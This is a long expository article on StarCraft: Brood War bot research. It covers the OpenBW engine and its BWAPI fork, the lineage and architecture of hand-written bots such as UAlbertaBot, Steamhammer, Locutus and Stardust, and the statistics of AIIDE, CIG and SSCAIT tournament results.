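A bot written for BWAPI gets information such as a unit's hit points by calling functions, and it doesn't depend on where those functions get their data. OpenBW's developers used this to connect existing bots to their engine. They made a fork of BWAPI, a separate copy of its source code, and replaced the parts that read StarCraft's memory with parts that read OpenBW's data. They kept the event loop and the functions that bots call the same.

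The author still has to recompile the bot, because a file built for the original BWAPI depends on Blizzard's program. According to the fork's documentation, *BWAPI for OpenBW*, an author on Windows links the bot to a different library file, while an author on Linux usually doesn't need to link anything. On Linux, the bot compiles to a shared object, the equivalent of a Windows DLL. A program called BWAPILauncher then replaces StarCraft and the injector, and reads the same settings file as the original BWAPI.

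For a match, the user starts BWAPILauncher twice, once for each bot. The two copies exchange commands over a network connection or, if they are on the same computer, through a local socket or a pipe. Both must be set to load the same map, or each bot starts on its own map and the game breaks.

On Linux, all this works without Wine or a virtual machine, and users can compile everything as ordinary 64-bit software. TorchCraft supports this setup, but only as a shared object inside the game. Its separate client program works with the original game but not with OpenBW. Java programmers needed another layer, so OpenBW's contributors developed BWAPI4J for Windows and Linux.

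### Speed and copying the game

A user can turn off OpenBW's graphics with one setting or one call from the bot. The engine then draws nothing and has no menus to click through, and a researcher can run as many games in parallel as the hardware allows. The speed of a single game is less clear. In August 2017, Coxe asked what frame rate two bots could reach on Linux, compared with the usual tournament software on virtual Windows machines. In reply, imp42 said OpenBW would "definitely be faster" but gave no number.

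For many bots, a faster engine helps only up to a point, because the bot's own computation limits the game's speed. Pluto's network takes about 15 milliseconds per decision on a modern graphics card and makes one decision every six frames, which averages 2.5 milliseconds per frame. Even an infinitely fast engine could not run the bot at more than 400 frames a second, so a game of 36,000 frames would take at least 90 seconds. A simple hand-written bot that needs only a fraction of a millisecond per frame would gain much more from a faster engine.

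An open engine also makes it possible to save the game's state and return to it later. OpenBW's viewer can rewind a replay, which StarCraft can't do because it keeps no earlier states. The usual way to rewind is to store a copy of the whole state every so often, return to the nearest earlier copy and play forward from there. A search program also needs to save and restore states, so that it can try an attack, see how it ends, then return to the same position and try a retreat. BWAPI's standard functions were designed for a game that can't do this, so a researcher has to work with OpenBW's own code.

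A bot that searches with the full engine has to replace the enemy units hidden by the fog of war with its own guesses, because using the real ones from the copied game would be cheating. The search is also slow. Looking ten seconds ahead means computing 238 frames, and doing that even once within a single 42-millisecond frame would take an engine that runs at about 5,700 frames a second. Small combat simulators, which leave out most of the game, are therefore still useful.

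### Blizzard's files and the law

OpenBW still needs three of Blizzard's game archives to start, *Stardat.mpq*, *Broodat.mpq* and *Patch_rt.mpq*, which users can copy from version 1.16.1 or 1.18. In one post, imp42 wrote that these archives contain unit statistics, images and sounds, but in a later one wrote that OpenBW needed them only for graphics and sound. The first description is more plausible, because the engine needs statistics such as a marine's hit points even when it draws nothing.

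These files are central to the team's view of its legal position, which imp42 set out in the OpenBW thread. The volunteers wrote their own code without access to Blizzard's source code, and nobody can own the rules of a game. Artwork, sounds and character names carry more legal risk, so the project distributes none of Blizzard's files and asks users to supply their own from a legal copy. (The Docker image from Prague does include the game.) Even after Blizzard made the old game free in 2017, imp42 was not sure the project had the right to host the files.

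Some of this is sound, at least in the United States, where copyright protects a game's code and art but not its rules. But imp42's claim that nobody can patent software is too strong, because the US patent office grants patents on some software inventions. The more serious weakness is that tscmoo both disassembled the original game and wrote the new engine. Companies that want to imitate a program safely often use a "clean room", in which one group studies the original and describes what it does, and a second group, which has never seen it, writes the new code. Without that separation, Blizzard could argue more easily, if it ever sued, that parts of the new engine were copied from the old one.

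Players in the thread worried about this from the first day, and several expected Blizzard's lawyers to end the project. Others were more hopeful, and one recalled that Blizzard had objected only to the name of FreeCraft, an older free engine for Blizzard-style strategy games. In October 2017, imp42 said that Blizzard had never approached the team. Blizzard's tolerance of BWAPI suggests that it may not care much about a tool used mainly by bot authors, but it might react differently to a free game that competed with Remastered.

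### What does not carry over

The biggest loss with OpenBW on Linux is compiled Windows bots, which it can't run. A researcher who wants a particular opponent needs its source code and has to compile it. This is harder for bots that use Windows functions or come with separate Windows programs, so imp42's opinion that making the code work on Linux "should be a non-issue" was optimistic for them. Even tscmoo's own bot, Pluto, was released in 2026 as Windows files for StarCraft 1.16.1 and BWAPI 4.4.0, because tournaments use that combination. The AIIDE competition requires entrants to publish their source code, so researchers have a large collection of bots that they can at least try to recompile.

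OpenBW also lacks Blizzard's built-in AI. The opponent in a single-player game does nothing, so researchers can't use the engine to repeat experiments that measured a bot against the built-in AI. The fork allows only two players per game, and neither can use the original StarCraft. In early 2018, OpenBW had no interface for a human player, so tests against people required the original game.

OpenBW reproduces version 1.16.1 and can't read replays from Remastered, which uses a different file format. Blizzard's patch notes also list fixes for stuck dragoons and for the Valkyrie, a Terran aircraft. Some players doubted that the dragoon fix had worked, but a single extra Valkyrie missile would be enough to make a replay diverge from the original game. Researchers using OpenBW to study human games are therefore mostly limited to games from before the summer of 2017.

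The fork is also tied to an old version of the interface, listed in its documentation as BWAPI 4.2.0. The documentation says that changes may break bots at any time and that the main project will eventually support OpenBW. In January 2018, imp42 expected this to happen in BWAPI 5. That version still doesn't support OpenBW, and since work on BWAPI has nearly stopped, there is little reason to expect support soon.

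### Who has used it

Spectators were among the first to use OpenBW. Within days of the announcement, its replay viewer could open replays directly from SSCAIT, and in January 2017 a commentator used it to present that tournament's finals. The replay website Starlog.gg later built the viewer into its pages. Facebook's researchers could train on OpenBW through TorchCraft, the library their bot CherryPi used.

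Switching tournaments to OpenBW was harder. In January 2018, imp42 wrote that the team was looking into it, but the organisers had to consider the bots compiled over the years, and CILab was still using version 1.16.1 of Blizzard's game in 2022.

The new engine suits projects that start from source code. StarSkirmish, a 2026 benchmark in which language models write Brood War bots, runs all its games on OpenBW. In the first version, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), each of 62 bots played every other bot six times on rented cloud computers, for a total of 11,346 games. Nine of the bots were established ones written by people, and these first had to be made to work on OpenBW. *StarSkirmish Bench* and *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* both give the interface as BWAPI 4.4.0, so the benchmark probably uses a newer BWAPI fork than the one in OpenBW's documentation.

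The engine has changed little since its first two years. In April 2018, imp42 described it as "pretty much complete" and receiving only occasional small improvements. Because version 1.16.1 will never change, the engine doesn't have to keep up with new patches. A researcher who finds a replay that diverges in 2026 may have to correct the engine themselves, which is possible now that its code is public.

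## How hand-written bots work and which descend from which

BWAPI lets a bot read where its units are and give them orders, but the bot's author has to program how it chooses those orders, which takes a lot of code. Dan Gant's bot PurpleWave had 23,162 lines before it was a year old, according to his answers in *PurpleWave Survey*, one of the questionnaires that AIIDE's organisers send to entrants. The Terran bot Iron had about 20,000, according to *Iron Survey*. Many newcomers have therefore started from a working bot, most often the University of Alberta's UAlbertaBot.

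### Inside UAlbertaBot

Six students led by Churchill and Buro built the first version of UAlbertaBot in summer 2010. It played Zerg and had serious bugs in its early game. Churchill and a student, Sterling Oersten, rewrote it completely for 2011 and switched to Protoss. Churchill explains in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* (2016) that they switched partly because a Zerg player has to arrange buildings like a maze to slow early attackers, and the group had done little work on placing buildings.

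The new version had a military chain of command, which *Incorporating Search Algorithms into RTS Game Agents* (Churchill and Buro, 2012) describes in detail. A game commander at the top makes the large decisions. Below it, one branch runs the economy and another runs the fighting, and each passes narrower orders down to its own managers. A manager gets only the information it needs, so a programmer can replace one without changing the rest. In 2010 every part followed a script. In 2011 a search program took over build-order planning, while the other parts remained scripted.

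The strategy manager picks an opening, and the production manager works through it as a queue. Each item has a priority and may be "blocking", which means the items behind it must wait. If an item is not blocking, the bot can build the next one first when it has enough resources for that one sooner. After the opening, the strategy manager supplies only a goal, such as eight zealots (basic Protoss foot soldiers) and four dragoons. The Build Order Search System (BOSS) then finds a fast sequence of workers, buildings and units that reaches that goal.

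The worker manager gives every worker a job. According to Churchill's wiki page *UAlbertaBot Worker Allocation* (2020), the manager sends idle workers to the nearest base, up to three per mineral patch, and keeps three on each refinery. Other managers can borrow workers for scouting, building or defence, but in the 2012 version a bug made all the workers chase any enemy scout that arrived early in the game. The bot lost several games because its workers were not mining.

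Combat units belong to squads. The combat commander sends a squad to a place on the map, and once the squad gets close to the enemy, a micro manager takes over its individual units. The 2011 bot waited until it had enough zealots, then sent them at the enemy base in a steady stream and never retreated. Since 2012 it has run each battle through a combat simulator, SparCraft. The squad advances if the simulated fight ends well and otherwise retreats towards its own base.

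The prediction can flip whenever a unit enters or leaves view, which is probably why StarCraft AI's page *UAlbertaBot* mentions units "dancing" back and forth. Other bots had similar trouble. Jay Scott's *StarCraft bots* (2016) describes Protoss units that ran into tank fire, retreated, lost sight of the tanks and ran straight back.

Even a simple order to shoot needs care. StarCraft cancels an attack if the unit gets another order before the shot has done its damage. Churchill and Buro found that a dragoon needs 7 frames to complete a shot and can fire again 23 frames after it started, so it has 16 frames, or two thirds of a second, in which to move. BWAPI doesn't report the exact frame of the damage. They therefore took the length of each unit's attack from StarCraft's animation files and calculated

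damage frame = first frame of the attack animation + attack frames.

A bot that waits until then can use the remaining time to back away from an enemy with a shorter range, a technique called kiting. StarCraft was not quite as regular as this formula requires, and in 2012 they were still working on it.

### One decision, from sighting to building

Suppose UAlbertaBot is playing Protoss and an enemy dark templar walks into its base. Dark templar are permanently cloaked, and nothing can attack them unless a detector is nearby. According to Churchill, in *UAlbertaBot Build Orders* (2020), a cloaked enemy is one of the events that make the bot plan again. The decision then passes through these parts:

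1. The information manager records the dark templar.
2. The production manager finds that a replanning event has occurred. It deletes the rest of its queue, even if the opening isn't finished, and asks the strategy manager for a new goal.
3. The strategy manager returns one, say six more zealots and two photon cannons. Photon cannons are stationary guns that also reveal cloaked units. The bot asks for them only if somebody has written a rule to that effect.
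4. BOSS turns the goal into an ordered list. It puts a forge before the cannons, because the game requires one, and adds whatever supply and workers are needed.
5. When the bot can afford the forge, the building manager finds a place for it and borrows a worker. The worker's job changes to "move", then to "build", and afterwards it goes back to mining.

Step 4 can take a while. In the 2011 competition a bot had 55 milliseconds per frame for all its computation, and BOSS got only the time the other managers left over. The bot could spread one search over as many as 50 frames, about two seconds, because a better plan for the next few minutes was worth a short delay. The micro manager has to finish within the frame because its orders can't wait that long. An older overview, Churchill's *Artificial Intelligence* (2014), describes a shortcut for cloaked units, in which the bot orders a detector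 without searching.

The bot responds more slowly to an early attack. The other events that trigger a new plan are an empty queue, a shortage of supply and the death of a worker or building, so seeing a dozen zerglings on their way doesn't trigger one. The bot can send workers to help defend, but it keeps to its opening until the queue runs out or the zerglings kill a worker or building, and by then a photon cannon may come too late.

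### Other ways to divide the work

*StarCraft Bots and Competitions*, by Churchill, Preuss and colleagues, compares the source code of seven bots, including UAlbertaBot. All of them split the game into smaller problems, either by level, from strategy down to single units, or by task, such as mining and scouting. Two parts of a program may then need the same unit or the same minerals. In BroodwarBotQ, the parts bid for units according to how useful each unit would be. In BTHAI, the first part to request money gets it. In AIUR, a spending manager instead chooses what the other managers buy, based on the money available.

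Skynet, a Protoss bot by the British software engineer Andrew Smith, has three levels. The top module directs a set of tactical modules, which put tasks in a queue, and specialised code carries out each kind of task. Skynet controlled dragoons especially well, and a single one could kill several of UAlbertaBot's zealots by kiting them. Like most of the seven bots, it followed a predefined script at the top level.

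Igor Dimitrijevic began Iron in 2016 and gave its individual units much more freedom. Each unit is an agent that can switch among 25 behaviours at any time, and by default it goes to destroy the main enemy base. According to BWEM's *Iron*, Dimitrijevic designed the behaviours to avoid indecision, one of the most common faults in bots. About 25 temporary strategies can take control of several agents when a job needs coordination. Every type of unit, building and research also has its own "expert", which calculates how urgently it needs resources. However, the experts depend on weights that Dimitrijevic set by hand and found hard to maintain.

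PurpleWave, which Gant began in January 2017 in the programming language Scala, is somewhere in between. A strategy is a network of reusable tasks, each with a priority, and the program gives them minerals, supply and units in order of priority. The tasks set goals for their units rather than controlling them directly, and each unit tries to reach its goal safely.

PurpleWave groups nearby units into temporary squads and simulates a battle between the two sides. The simulation ignores terrain and collisions to save time, so Gant corrects the result with a few rules, such as one against attacking through a narrow passage. Another rule discourages units from reversing a decision, more strongly when it is harder for them to escape. Dragoons facing marines can switch often between fighting and retreating, but zealots facing siege tanks have to commit to the fight or stay out of it. A unit may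 also ignore the squad's decision, for instance if it is cheap and about to kill something expensive, which Gant admits makes the army "a bit unruly at times".

BananaBrain is a Protoss bot by the Dutch software engineer Johan de Jong. Its main strength is the variety of its strategies, which de Jong describes in *AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition* as ranging from aggressive to defensive or greedy. An opponent can't prepare for all of them with one opening.

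Dimitrijevic thought that bots still gained more from simple algorithms and good mechanics than from AI techniques. StarCraft has so many rules that a bot that neglects some of them will lose to any opponent that accounts for them. This helps explain why most authors kept adding rules to their bots for so long.

### Reading the map

A StarCraft map stores only which small squares are walkable, which are buildable and where the resources are. Terrain analysis uses this data to identify regions (open areas), choke points (the narrow passages between regions) and base locations (the best sites for a headquarters).

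For years the standard library was Brood War Terrain Analyzer, or BWTA. *Terrain Analysis in Real-Time Strategy Games* presents its algorithm, which divides the walkable ground into polygons and finds the choke points between neighbouring ones. The distance to the nearest obstacle is large in the middle of an open field, shrinks as a unit enters a pass and grows again on the other side, so the choke point is where this distance is smallest along the unit's path.

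A base should be as close as possible to all the surrounding mineral patches and geysers, since workers walk that distance on every trip. The blog post *Finding Base Locations* (2012) points out that BWTA sometimes chose a worse site, and the post's author wrote a replacement from scratch.

The organisers of the 2010 competition at the Computational Intelligence in Games conference (CIG) could not declare a winner because BWTA crashed so many bots on their custom maps. The library was also slow, and it depended on other software that was hard to compile. Bruce Nielsen writes in *Locutus* that this typically kept bot authors from moving to newer versions of BWAPI. To avoid this, Nielsen stripped the analysis out of BWTA, so Locutus could play only on maps with a saved analysis.

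One replacement for BWTA, BWTA2, was at least ten times faster on the StarCraft maps that Uriarte and Ontañón tested in *Improving Terrain Analysis and Applications to RTS Game AI*, but its first analysis of a map could still delay a bot. The other, Dimitrijevic's Brood War Easy Map (BWEM), was first released in September 2015 and analyzes a map in less than a second, according to BWEM's *Features*. It needs no library except BWAPI, stores every small square's distance to the nearest edge, and updates its paths when somebody destroys a building or mineral patch that blocked the way. But BWEM's home page recommends BWTA2 to anyone who needs the exact outlines of regions.

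Other authors then built on BWEM. BWEB, for example, uses it to find places for buildings, including walls that close off most of a passage. Iron, SAIDA and Stardust use BWEM to analyse maps. Scott also considered BWEM for Steamhammer, but in *map analysis plans* he leaned towards extending the distance maps already in UAlbertaBot.

### The UAlbertaBot family

UAlbertaBot was easy to fork because its code was open, documented and divided into clear parts. Martin Rooijackers adapted the 2012 version to play Terran and called it LetaBot. The Zerg bot Overkill also came from UAlbertaBot. Churchill's group rewrote nearly every module for 2015 so the bot could play all three races and read its strategies from a text file.

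| Bot | Author | Race | Code it started from | Author's documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAlbertaBot (2010) | Churchill and students | Zerg, then Protoss, then all | own | project wiki, papers |
| Skynet (by 2011) | Andrew Smith | Protoss | own | source code |
| Iron (2016) | Igor Dimitrijevic | Terran | Stone, by the same author | BWEM website, questionnaire |
| Steamhammer (2016) | Jay Scott | all | UAlbertaBot | website, blog |
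| PurpleWave (2017) | Dan Gant | all, mainly Protoss | own | questionnaires |
| Locutus (2018) | Bruce Nielsen | Protoss | Steamhammer | project page, questionnaire |
| SAIDA (2018) | Samsung SDS team | Terran | UAlbertaBot, restructured | project page |
| Stardust (2020) | Bruce Nielsen | Protoss | own | project page, blog comments |
| BananaBrain (by 2022) | Johan de Jong | Protoss | own, as far as is known | questionnaire |

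Jay Scott released Steamhammer, a descendant of UAlbertaBot, in December 2016. He replaced parts of UAlbertaBot one at a time. Steamhammer has more features and more specific StarCraft skills than its parent, and is more complicated. Its *A tiny starter guide to the code* lists another combat simulator, called FAP, and says that the strategy manager no longer handles Zerg. The code's entry point is still named UAlbertaBotModule.

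Scott is now replacing the squads as well because, according to *Steamhammer*, they had accumulated too much code for special cases. Their replacements, called "teams", can contain any units, including workers, and serve any purpose. Version 6.2.4, from October 2026, has only a few teams. One controls carriers, large Protoss warships, and has improved their play "from absurd to poor", which Scott says is still good enough to beat most bots.

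Nielsen forked Steamhammer in 2018 to create Locutus, wanting to find out, without investing too much time, whether writing bots was enjoyable. Locutus concentrated on a strong economy and simple units, and Nielsen added a few trick openings aimed at weaknesses common among bots. It used BWEB to protect its second base with a wall made of a forge, a gateway and photon cannons. In *new bot Locutus*, Scott judged the wall about as good as those of other Protoss bots, though not the best possible for each map.

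SAIDA came out of a StarCraft programming contest that the South Korean company Samsung SDS held for its developers in 2017. Eight of them began work on the bot in January 2018. Their project page, *SAIDA* (Yoon, Jun and colleagues), describes it as "Based on UAlberta Bot and Fully restructured", so it belongs to that family, though little of the original may be left. SAIDA scouts constantly with units and the Terran scanner, which reveals a distant part of the map for a few seconds, and adapts its strategy and mix of units to what it finds. According to the notes by Bae, Jun and colleagues that came with the tournament version, a machine-learning model decides when to attack.

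### From Locutus to Stardust

Shortly after the 2018 AIIDE competition, Nielsen started a new bot from an empty project. Stardust appeared in 2020, and at first some people doubted that it was new. In *new bot Stardust* (2020), Scott called it "a development of Locutus by another name" because the downloaded file and the bot's play both closely resembled Locutus.

Nielsen explained in the comments that the download was Locutus, with an encrypted copy of Stardust inside. Only computers that had the key, such as those of the SSCAIT tournament, ran the new bot. Nielsen wanted viewers to be able to watch Stardust without letting competitors practise against it before the AIIDE deadline. Scott thought this was an underhand way around the custom of letting others download and run each bot, though it broke no explicit rule.

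The biggest technical change is in production, where Stardust has no fixed build orders. Its strategy code lists the units it wants in order of importance, and a producer works out what to build and when. UAlbertaBot also turns goals into plans, but its search is slow, so it replans only after one of a few events. Stardust's method is fast enough to recalculate everything in every frame. If the bot sees an early attack, it can immediately change what it builds, without first losing a worker. The resulting plans are slightly less efficient. For example, the bot won't briefly delay a worker to get its first zealot sooner.

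Stardust also moves its army differently from Locutus, which, like UAlbertaBot, moved its army back and forth along a line. Stardust uses boids, a method from computer animation in which each member of a flock follows a few simple rules about its neighbours. It keeps its units at a constant distance from the enemy's front, so they spread into a curve and nearly all of them can open fire at the same time. Nielsen notes in *Stardust* that the bot uses BWEM for maps and a modified version of FAP to predict fights. The first version still used few types of units and, in Nielsen's words, did not "really" understand bunkers or weapons that damage several units at once. But Nielsen thought it was already stronger than Locutus, because it reacted to what it saw instead of relying on counter-openings learned from earlier games.

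### What shared code did to the field

When AIIDE began requiring open source code in 2011, Churchill hoped that newcomers would save time and that each year's bots would be at least as strong as the previous year's. Newcomers did save time. Nielsen had a competitive bot within about half a year, and the AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition was still offering UAlbertaBot as sample code in 2024. Churchill also reused UAlbertaBot's architecture in CommandCenter, a starter bot for StarCraft II.

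Open code also helped developers who didn't fork another bot. Gant wrote PurpleWave independently but learned a lot from reading the code of UAlbertaBot, Skynet, Iron and tscmoo's bot. InfestedArtosis is a newer Java bot whose developer thanks Gant for advice and McRave's developer for code.

In 2018, four bots that differed little from Locutus entered AIIDE, and the organisers eventually disqualified two of them for being too similar. Near-copies distort a tournament even if nobody cheats. Suppose a bot plays equally often against ten opponents, six of them unrelated and four of them copies of one bot, and its author finds an opening that raises its win rate against the copies from 50 to 90 percent. Its overall win rate rises by 16 percentage points. If only one copy had entered, the same opening would have raised it by less than 6.

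Tournament organisers and bot authors tried to limit which forks could compete. Another tournament, AIST (2018), required forks to differ from the original in at least 15 percent of their code, with changes that were "significant and not filler", though its organisers conceded that this was subjective. Nielsen instead changed the licences of Locutus and Stardust so that nobody may enter a fork of either in a tournament without Nielsen's permission, although Nielsen expects to accept most Zerg or Terran versions of Stardust. Nielsen also thought Locutus might have done better at AIIDE 2018 if its openness had not let SAIDA and Facebook's CherryPi train against a recent version.

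It is harder to show that forks inherit weaknesses. In *AIIDE 2018 what AIUR learned*, Scott looked at which of AIUR's openings had worked against each opponent. AIUR won only 5 of 100 games against Locutus, all with two early-attack openings, and the pattern against Locutus's relatives was somewhat similar. A copied defence would produce this result, but five wins are too few to prove much. The evidence for an inherited fault at CIG 2018 is weaker. Overkill and Steamhammer, whose common parent is UAlbertaBot, both played their build orders wrongly, but Scott's *CIG 2018* reports that UAlbertaBot itself seemed unaffected and that Tyr, a bot with unrelated code, had the same problem.

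Forking seems to have been most useful for getting started. In *SSCAIT 2022 prospects*, Scott expected Krasi0, Stardust and BananaBrain to take the top places. None of the three appears to be a fork of UAlbertaBot, and Krasi0 is just as old as UAlbertaBot. SAIDA is the strongest counterexample, but its eight developers had rebuilt the code they started from.

In 2017 Gant thought that rule-based bots were close to their ceiling and that further progress would come from machine learning. Tscmoo has since turned to machine learning with Pluto, but hand-written bots have also kept improving. When Scott released Steamhammer 6.2.4, its random-race version played better than before but had a lower rating, because its opponents had improved so quickly in the preceding months. Scott suspects that their developers now use AI to write code. If so, newcomers would have less reason to fork an existing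 bot, since they would no longer have to write 20,000 lines by hand. Scott's page now says that "with AI coding, you can start anywhere," though it still recommends several bots as starting points.

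## What tournaments and ladders show

Tournaments and ladders supply most of the evidence about which bots are strong. They only compare bots with each other, so a bot can improve and still lose rating points, as Steamhammer did. A tournament runs for a few days or weeks and produces a winner, while a ladder keeps matching bots and updating their ratings. The main tournaments have been AIIDE, CIG (later CoG) and the student tournament SSCAIT. Steamhammer's author now quotes ratings from the BASIL ladder.

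### The three competitions

Weber ran the first AIIDE competition in 2010 on two laptops, starting every game by hand. The full-game event took about 60 games and used double elimination, in which a bot drops out after losing two matches. Overmind, a Zerg bot by a large team at the University of California, Berkeley, won. Some people complained that the result depended too much on lucky pairings, so Churchill and Buro, who took over in 2011, switched to a round robin, in which every bot plays every other bot the same number of times. The bot with the highest win rate comes first, and there is no final.

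In each AIIDE round, every pair of bots plays one game on the same map. Rounds continue on successive maps until time runs out, so the number of games per pair depends on how many bots enter and how long the computers are available. Each pair played 30 games in 2011 and 290 in 2023. The ten maps come from professional tournaments, and since 2011 bot authors have known them months in advance, as human players do.

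CIG held its first complete competition in 2011 and became CoG in 2019, when the conference changed its name. Its early competitions took place within weeks of AIIDE's, and many authors sent the same bot to both. To keep the results interesting, the CIG organisers changed some rules, most importantly by keeping the maps secret. In 2014 they used 20 unknown maps. They dropped the secrecy in 2016 because, as Čertický and colleagues report, authors had rarely exploited knowledge of the maps. For CoG 2023, the organisers asked each entrant for a number and combined the numbers to seed the random choice of maps, so that nobody could control the choice, according to the *2023 Rules* (2023) from GIST, the South Korean institute where CILab is now based.

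SSCAIT began in 2011 as part of an AI course at Comenius University in Bratislava, where 50 students entered bots for extra points. It opened to everyone the next year. It ran a ladder for most of the year and held a tournament each winter. It streamed its games live, one at a time, which made them popular with viewers but limited how many could be played. In 2017/18, its 78 bots played each other only twice, which still took 6,006 games.

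SSCAIT awarded two titles. The student title went to the best bot written by a single student, and the other went to the winner of a double-elimination bracket for the 16 bots with the most wins, whether or not students wrote them. Facebook's CherryPi won that bracket in 2017/18. It lost 0–3 to KillerBot, came back through the losers' half and beat KillerBot 4–2 in the final. Čertický and colleagues credit the experience CherryPi had gained from its earlier games against KillerBot. That is possible, but such short matches are weak evidence, since two equally strong bots would finish a best-of-five match 3–0 either way one time in four.

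Steamhammer's *tournament history* lists no SSCAIT tournament after December 2022. It describes AIIDE's ranking as the most accurate because AIIDE runs the most games under the most careful conditions.

### Running thousands of games

Churchill and Jason Lorenz, an undergraduate, wrote software in summer 2011 to run the games automatically. With this program, the StarCraft AI Tournament Manager, AIIDE could play 2,340 games in the time that 60 had taken the year before. CIG and SSCAIT later adopted it too. One computer acts as the server and any number of others as clients, and each game needs two clients:

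1. Every two seconds, the server checks whether two clients are free. If another pair is still starting its game, the server waits.
2. It sends the two clients the bots, the map and the version of BWAPI that each bot needs.
3. Each client cleans its StarCraft folder and starts the game. A tournament module inside StarCraft updates a small status file every few frames.
4. The client watches this file for crashes, slow frames and the end of the game.
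5. It sends the server the result, the replay and any files the bot has written. It then closes whatever programs the game left running, so that a crashed bot can't slow down the next game.

The average game at AIIDE 2021 lasted 12 minutes and 14 seconds on the game's clock but took only 2 minutes and 45 seconds to run, according to Memorial University's results. At that speed, playing all 6,737 games one after another would have taken almost 13 days.

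The rules for CoG 2023, which GIST based on AIIDE's, show what a bot has to cope with. The organisers stop a game after 85,714 frames, an hour at the Fastest setting, and the side with the higher in-game score wins. They run StarCraft without any delay between frames but choose "Normal" speed in the game's menu, which means that orders take effect after three frames instead of six. A bot should finish its work within 42 milliseconds per frame, and it loses immediately if

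- one frame takes more than 10 seconds,
- ten frames take more than 1 second each, or
- 320 frames take more than 55 milliseconds each.

A bot that crashes StarCraft loses. The rules allow some well-known tricks, such as ordering workers to a mineral patch so they pass through enemy units, but forbid others, such as making workers fly.

Crashes and slow frames have decided many games. In 2011, 268 crashes or failed starts and 76 time-outs ended about 15 percent of all games. By 2021 the share had fallen to 4.5 percent, but the failures were concentrated in a few bots. BananaBrain, which finished second that year, lost 274 games, 97 of them by time-out. At AIIDE 2013, the Protoss bot Ximp crashed in every game on one of the ten maps. Churchill thought it would otherwise have easily finished third instead of fourth.

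The worst case may be Steamhammer at CIG 2018, where it crashed in 1,553 of its 3,250 games. It won 66 percent of the others but finished 17th of 27 with an overall win rate of 35 percent. Scott's *Steamhammer's version history* (2025) attributes the crashes mainly to a bug that testing had missed and that depended on how the opponent played. The win rate without the crashes is a better measure of Steamhammer's tactics, though even that may be misleading if the bug occurred more often against some opponents than others.

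The organisers also have to work out which program failed. In August 2011, *Cumulative Tournament Results* (Churchill, 2011) corrected an error that had recorded bots as crashed when they were waiting for an opponent that never started. Churchill could recover the true results because the missing bot never got past frame 0. In other cases, nobody can tell which bot failed. GIST's result codes for the 2021 competition include one for games in which both bots stopped updating their status for 60 seconds, and these games don't count.

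### Who has won AIIDE

Čertický and colleagues list the AIIDE winners up to 2017 without their win rates, so some are missing below.

| Year | Winner | Win rate | Entrants | Games per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Overmind | (knockout) | 17 | – |
| 2011 | Skynet | 88.9% | 13 | 30 |
| 2012 | Skynet | – | 10 | 184 |
| 2013 | UAlbertaBot | – | 8 | 200 |
| 2014 | IceBot | – | 18 | 67 |
| 2015 | tscmoo | 88.52% | 22 | 90 |
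| 2016 | Iron | – | 21 | 90 |
| 2017 | ZZZKBot | 83.11% | 28 | 110 |
| 2018 | SAIDA | – | 27 | about 100 |
| 2019 | Locutus | 90.24% | 14 | 100 |
| 2021 | Stardust | 95.63% | 10 | 150 |
| 2023 | BananaBrain | 84.54% | 9 | 290 |

AIIDE also held the competition in 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2025, but Steamhammer's tournament history gives only Steamhammer's own results for those years. In 2025 Steamhammer finished sixth of 11, winning 49 percent of its games. AIIDE's *call for starcraft ai competition* (2026) announced another edition for that year, and Scott finished a new version of Steamhammer for it in October.

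A bot's win rate depends on who else entered, so the win rates don't measure progress from one year to the next. Stardust's 95.63 percent in 2021 is the highest in the table. That year it won 126 of its 150 games against BananaBrain, the runner-up. Two years later, it won only 52 percent of its games against BananaBrain and finished second.

### How precise a win rate is

Skynet won 320 of its 360 games in 2011, or 88.9 percent. If the games were independent and Skynet had the same chance of winning each one, the standard error of this figure would be

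√(0.889 × 0.111 / 360) ≈ 0.0166.

The 95 percent margin is 1.96 standard errors, or 3.2 percentage points, so Skynet's true win rate would lie between about 86 and 92 percent. UAlbertaBot came second with 79.4 percent, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck.

But Skynet's chance of winning varied by opponent. According to Memorial University's table of the 2011 results, it won all 30 games against each of five opponents, and only 11 of 30 against the Protoss bot Aiur. This variation makes the result more precise if the question is only how Skynet would do against the same 12 opponents again, because the games against those five were hardly in doubt. A calculation that treats each opponent separately gives a margin of 2.7 points.

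An estimate of how Skynet would do against *other* bots is effectively based on a sample of 12 opponents rather than 360 games, so the margin of error grows to about 12 points. Even that is probably too small, because the 12 were the bots entered that year, not a random sample.

The games against one opponent weren't independent either. Most bots in 2011 followed a fixed script, so if Skynet's opening beat another bot's script on one map, it would probably do so again on that map. If the games came in groups of three that always ended the same way, the 360 games would contain only as much information as 120, and the margin of error would grow from 3.2 points to 5.6. Since 2012, bots have also been able to learn from earlier games, so one result can directly affect the next.

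Playing more games reduces only the error due to luck in individual games. In 2017, ZZZKBot won with a win rate of 83.11 percent, ahead of PurpleWave with 82.53 and Iron with 81.52. Each played nearly 3,000 games. Even if all of these games were independent, the margin of error for the difference between the first two would be 1.9 points, more than three times the actual difference. Iron led for most of the tournament but didn't learn between games. The other two did, and they passed it around round 85 of 110, so Iron would have won an 80-round tournament.

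### First place without beating second

In 2023, BananaBrain also took the lead late, around round 145 of 290. Its final win rate was 84.54 percent, against 83.43 for Stardust. Yet the table in *AIIDE 2023* (2023), a blog post with the full results, shows that Stardust won slightly more of the games between them:

| Opponent | BananaBrain's win rate | Stardust's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| each other | 48% | 52% |
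| PurpleWave | 58% | 55% |
| Steamhammer | 97% | 92% |
| McRave | 86% | 95% |
| Microwave | 95% | 90% |
| Dragon | 94% | 92% |
| UAlbertaBot | 99% | 91% |
| InfestedArtosis | 100% | 100% |

BananaBrain made up for this mainly by beating weaker opponents more reliably. UAlbertaBot, which finished eighth of nine, won 9 percent of its games against Stardust but only 1 percent against BananaBrain. Each opponent counts for an eighth of a bot's overall win rate, so this difference alone was worth one percentage point, almost all of BananaBrain's lead over Stardust.

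The head-to-head result was also close enough to be luck, since the margin of error for 290 games is about 6 percentage points, and it depended heavily on the map. According to *AIIDE 2023 map tables by bot*, BananaBrain won 86 percent of its games against Stardust on Destination but 14 percent on Polaris. The post warns that results from 29 games per map are noisy, but chance alone would rarely move one by more than 18 points. If the organisers had left out BananaBrain's two worst maps, it would have won 56 percent of its games against Stardust. So the 2023 results don't really settle which of the two was stronger.

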